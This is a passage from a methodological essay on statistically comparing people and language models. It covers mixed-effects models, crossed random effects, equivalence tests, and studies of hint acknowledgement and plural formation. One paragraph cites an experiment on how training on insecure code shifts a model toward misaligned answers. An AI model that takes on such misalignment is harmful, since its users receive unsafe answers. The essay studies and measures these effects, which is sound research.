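Researchers often make these comparisons with mixed-effects models. These are regressions that combine fixed effects, whose specific values are of interest, with random effects, which the researcher treats as draws from a population. For acknowledgement, one could write

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y_{pi} = 1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_p + u_p + v_i + w_i L_p.$$

Here $y_{pi}$ is 1 if participant $p$ acknowledges the hint in item $i$, and $L_p$ is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The gap in log odds is $\beta_1$. The random effect $u_p$ is the participant's general readiness to acknowledge hints, $v_i$ is how readily everyone acknowledges the hint in item $i$, and $w_i$ allows the gap to differ between items. The effects of participants and items are crossed because each participant answers several items and several participants answer each item.

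Crossed effects matter for the human data too. The human standard error of 0.020 in the second test assumes that each person received a separate draw of ten questions from a large pool. Suppose instead that all 100 people answered the same ten questions, and that people's acknowledgement rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20. The choice of questions then adds a standard error of $0.20/\sqrt{10} = 0.063$, and $z$ falls from 3.8 to 2.0. Recruiting more people wouldn't reduce this added error.

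Giving people and the model the same questions makes the comparison more precise if the same hints are easy for both to acknowledge. With $k$ shared questions, the choice of questions contributes a variance of

$$\frac{s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2r s_h s_m}{k}$$

to the gap, where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and model rates across questions and $r$ is the correlation between those rates. In the invented data, $s_m$ is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1875} = 0.335$. If $s_h$ is 0.20 and $r$ is 0.5, this part of the standard error is 0.029 with 100 shared questions and 0.039 with separate sets of 100.

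Nadaf's study shows how much pairing can help when the correlation is high. One experiment compared two datasets, insecure code and the same code presented as educational, by how far the first step of training on each would shift a model towards misaligned answers. Across 75 groups of prompts, the two measurements correlated at 0.99. They differed by about 7% of the shared baseline, but the interval for the difference was well above zero. With equal spreads, a correlation of 0.99 reduces the standard error of a difference to a tenth of what separate prompts would give. Without that reduction, the effect would have been too small to detect. People and models are unlikely to agree so closely about which hints to mention.

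### Giving each run a participant number

To fit a mixed-effects model, the researcher has to put something in the participant column for each output. Suppose she labels the first sample on every question participant 101, the second participant 102, and so on up to 120. If every sample came from a fresh context, these 20 participants have the same probabilities on the same 100 questions. Their average rates would have a standard deviation of only

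$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.1875}{100}} = 0.027,$$

and the standard error of their mean would be 0.006. A comparison of the 100 people's rates with the 20 runs' rates would then give a test statistic of about 7.2.

The figure of 0.006 is correct for a claim about this model on exactly these 100 questions. It doesn't account for how the result might differ with other questions or another model. Including $w_i$ in the regression would account for the uncertainty about questions, but not about models.

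In each of its first two studies, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) ran 400 independent sessions, half with a ChatGPT model and half with a Qwen model. In each session, the model made several choices about two fictional currencies of equal value. The researchers treated each session as an "agent" with its own random intercept. This accounts for any similarity between choices within a session and is adequate for comparing these two models on these choices. But all 200 ChatGPT agents share one set of weights, so adding more would provide no information about how other models behave.

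Brousse and Radpour analysed their ratings of "even" and "only" sentences with random intercepts for participants and items, which correspond to $u_p$ and $v_i$. The difference between the two kinds of sentence was 1.38 points larger for Llama than for people, with a standard error of 0.03. The human difference had a standard error of 0.09, although both estimates depend on the same 60 sentences. The 0.03 is probably smaller because the analysis had no term like $w_i$, which would have let individual sentences affect people and Llama differently. Llama's exaggeration would remain significant even with a standard error of 0.3, but the published standard error applies to a narrower claim than it appears to.

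Alternatively, the researcher could give all 2,000 outputs the same participant number. The column for "language model" and the column for this participant would then be identical, so the data couldn't separate $\beta_1$ from $u_p$. The software separates them by assuming that $u_p$ has the same variance for the model as for people. This is a mixed-effects version of the single-case test, although the software will label the coefficient as the difference between humans and language models.

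Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) seem to have used this approach in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, treating each of six models as one participant. They asked 160 people and the models to form plurals of invented words such as "bocket" in four languages. They ran a mixed-effects analysis on three sets of models, with crossed random effects for participants and items.

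| Models compared with people | Difference in log odds | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −1.61 | 0.66 | 0.015 |
| All except BERT | −0.18 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT-4 only | −0.06 | 1.29 | 0.96 |

The significant result in the first row depends on BERT, an older model that failed the task in every language. Pantelidou and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than half the items right, and the same rule would have excluded BERT. The standard error doubles in the last row because only one model is left to represent the category.

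### A null result is not evidence of equality

The last two rows are too imprecise to show that the models performed on par with people, which is what Pantelidou and colleagues conclude from them. For ChatGPT-4, a standard error of 1.29 gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 on either side of zero, so the odds of a correct answer could be more than ten times higher for either the model or people. People got about 92% of the plurals right, so models like ChatGPT-4 could average roughly anywhere from under 50% to over 99% without contradicting the result.

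The average across all four languages also combines differences in opposite directions, which partly cancel. Without BERT, the models did significantly better than people in English (p = 0.008), while the estimates for Catalan and Greek favoured people.

The single-case test has even less power in the invented dataset. With 99 degrees of freedom, $t$ has to reach 1.98 for significance at the 5% level, so the model would have to score below

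$$0.40 - 1.98 \times 0.201 \approx 0.001.$$

A model that acknowledged only one hint in 100 would not differ significantly from people on this test, so a p-value of 0.46 is very weak evidence that the model resembles a typical person.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any gap is negligible. The researcher first chooses the largest gap she would ignore, then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) If she chooses 10 points in either direction, the second test doesn't show equivalence, because its interval runs from 8 to 22 points. The interval from the fourth test runs from −11 to 41 points, so she would need a margin of more than 40 points to call models and people equivalent.

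For a single case, she also has to say what counts as typical. If she means the middle half of people, the range in the invented data is about 27% to 53%, and the model falls just outside it. This is compatible with the non-significant result, because a score outside the middle half can still be common.

### When only influenced answers count

Real studies usually calculate acknowledgement rates only from answers that the hint influenced. Across Young's six hint categories, the average share of answers that switched to the target ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A researcher would therefore discard more than half of every model's answers.

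Suppose the hints influence four of each person's ten answers and 500 of the model's 2,000 outputs, and the acknowledgement rates are still 40% and 25%. The 500 influenced outputs might be spread evenly, five per question, or the hint might work every time on 25 questions and never on the other 75. The table shows the test statistics, assuming the correlations within people and within questions stay the same.

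| Test | Every answer counts | Influenced outputs spread evenly | Influenced outputs on 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer independent | 8.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| People and questions | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Single case | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| One of many models | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The second test's result depends on how many questions contribute influenced outputs, which can't be determined from the total of 500. Each person's score is less precise when it is based on four answers instead of ten, so the human scores spread out more and the single-case result moves closer to zero. This makes the model look more typical, even though neither its behaviour nor people's has changed.

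People also differ in how many usable answers they provide. If each answer has a 40% chance of being influenced, and therefore usable, about one person in 20 will have at most one usable answer out of ten. Someone with exactly one can score only 0% or 100%, and the researcher has to decide whether that score should count as much as one based on eight answers.

There is a more serious problem, because the hints may influence people and the model on different questions. Suppose both acknowledge influential hints 20% of the time on hard questions and 50% of the time on easy ones. The model knows the answers to most of the easy questions, so five-sixths of its influenced answers are on hard ones. For people, the share is one-third. Their overall rates are

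$$\tfrac13 \times 0.20 + \tfrac23 \times 0.50 = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac56 \times 0.20 + \tfrac16 \times 0.50 = 0.25.$$

This reproduces the 15-point gap exactly, even though people and the language model are equally faithful on each kind of question. A researcher using any of the four tests would attribute the gap to the participants. A mixed-effects model with shared items could reveal the problem, but only if people and the language model both give influenced answers to enough of the same questions.

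### The five cases side by side

The table sets out what the five real cases count and what their results support.

| Case | Human unit | Model unit | Source of the interval | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings (Nisbett and Wilson) | One shopper with one choice, 52 in all | None | No interval needed for the main point, because nobody mentioned position | Position influenced some shoppers, who did not report it |
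| Planted hints (Young) | None | One switched answer in the pooled rates, or one of 12 models in the averages | Spread of rates across the models, if the model is the unit | These models acknowledge some of these hints more often than others |
| Choice blindness (Wu) | One swapped trial, 200 from 50 people | One pair of replies judged once, about 200 for each of 15 models | A formula for independent yes-or-no trials (the Wilson interval) | People seldom object to swaps, and these models seldom accept a misstated choice that is still in their context |
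| Decision weights (Plunkett and colleagues) | One person, in the separate study by Morris and colleagues | One weight, 500 from 100 characters in each of two models | About what 500 independent weights would give | These two fine-tuned models can report their weights for decisions like these |
| "Even" and "only" (Brousse and Radpour) | One of 108 participants | One rating, 4,800 from one model | Mixed-effects model with intercepts for participants and items | Llama 3.3 exaggerates the human difference on these sentences |

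The first two cases can't test for a gap between people and models, because each covers only one of the two. The single-case test of Plunkett's models would need the average correlation within characters, which the paper doesn't report, and the spread of the individual correlations in Morris's study. Brousse and Radpour's data would allow the second test and, with each participant's average ratings, the third. The fourth test would need more models.

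Only Wu has enough people and models for all four tests. With each person's and each model's scores, a researcher could estimate the variance between models from the fifteen models instead of assuming it. But the people had to remember their choices, while the models could read theirs in the context, so a significant result on any test could reflect this difference between the tasks.
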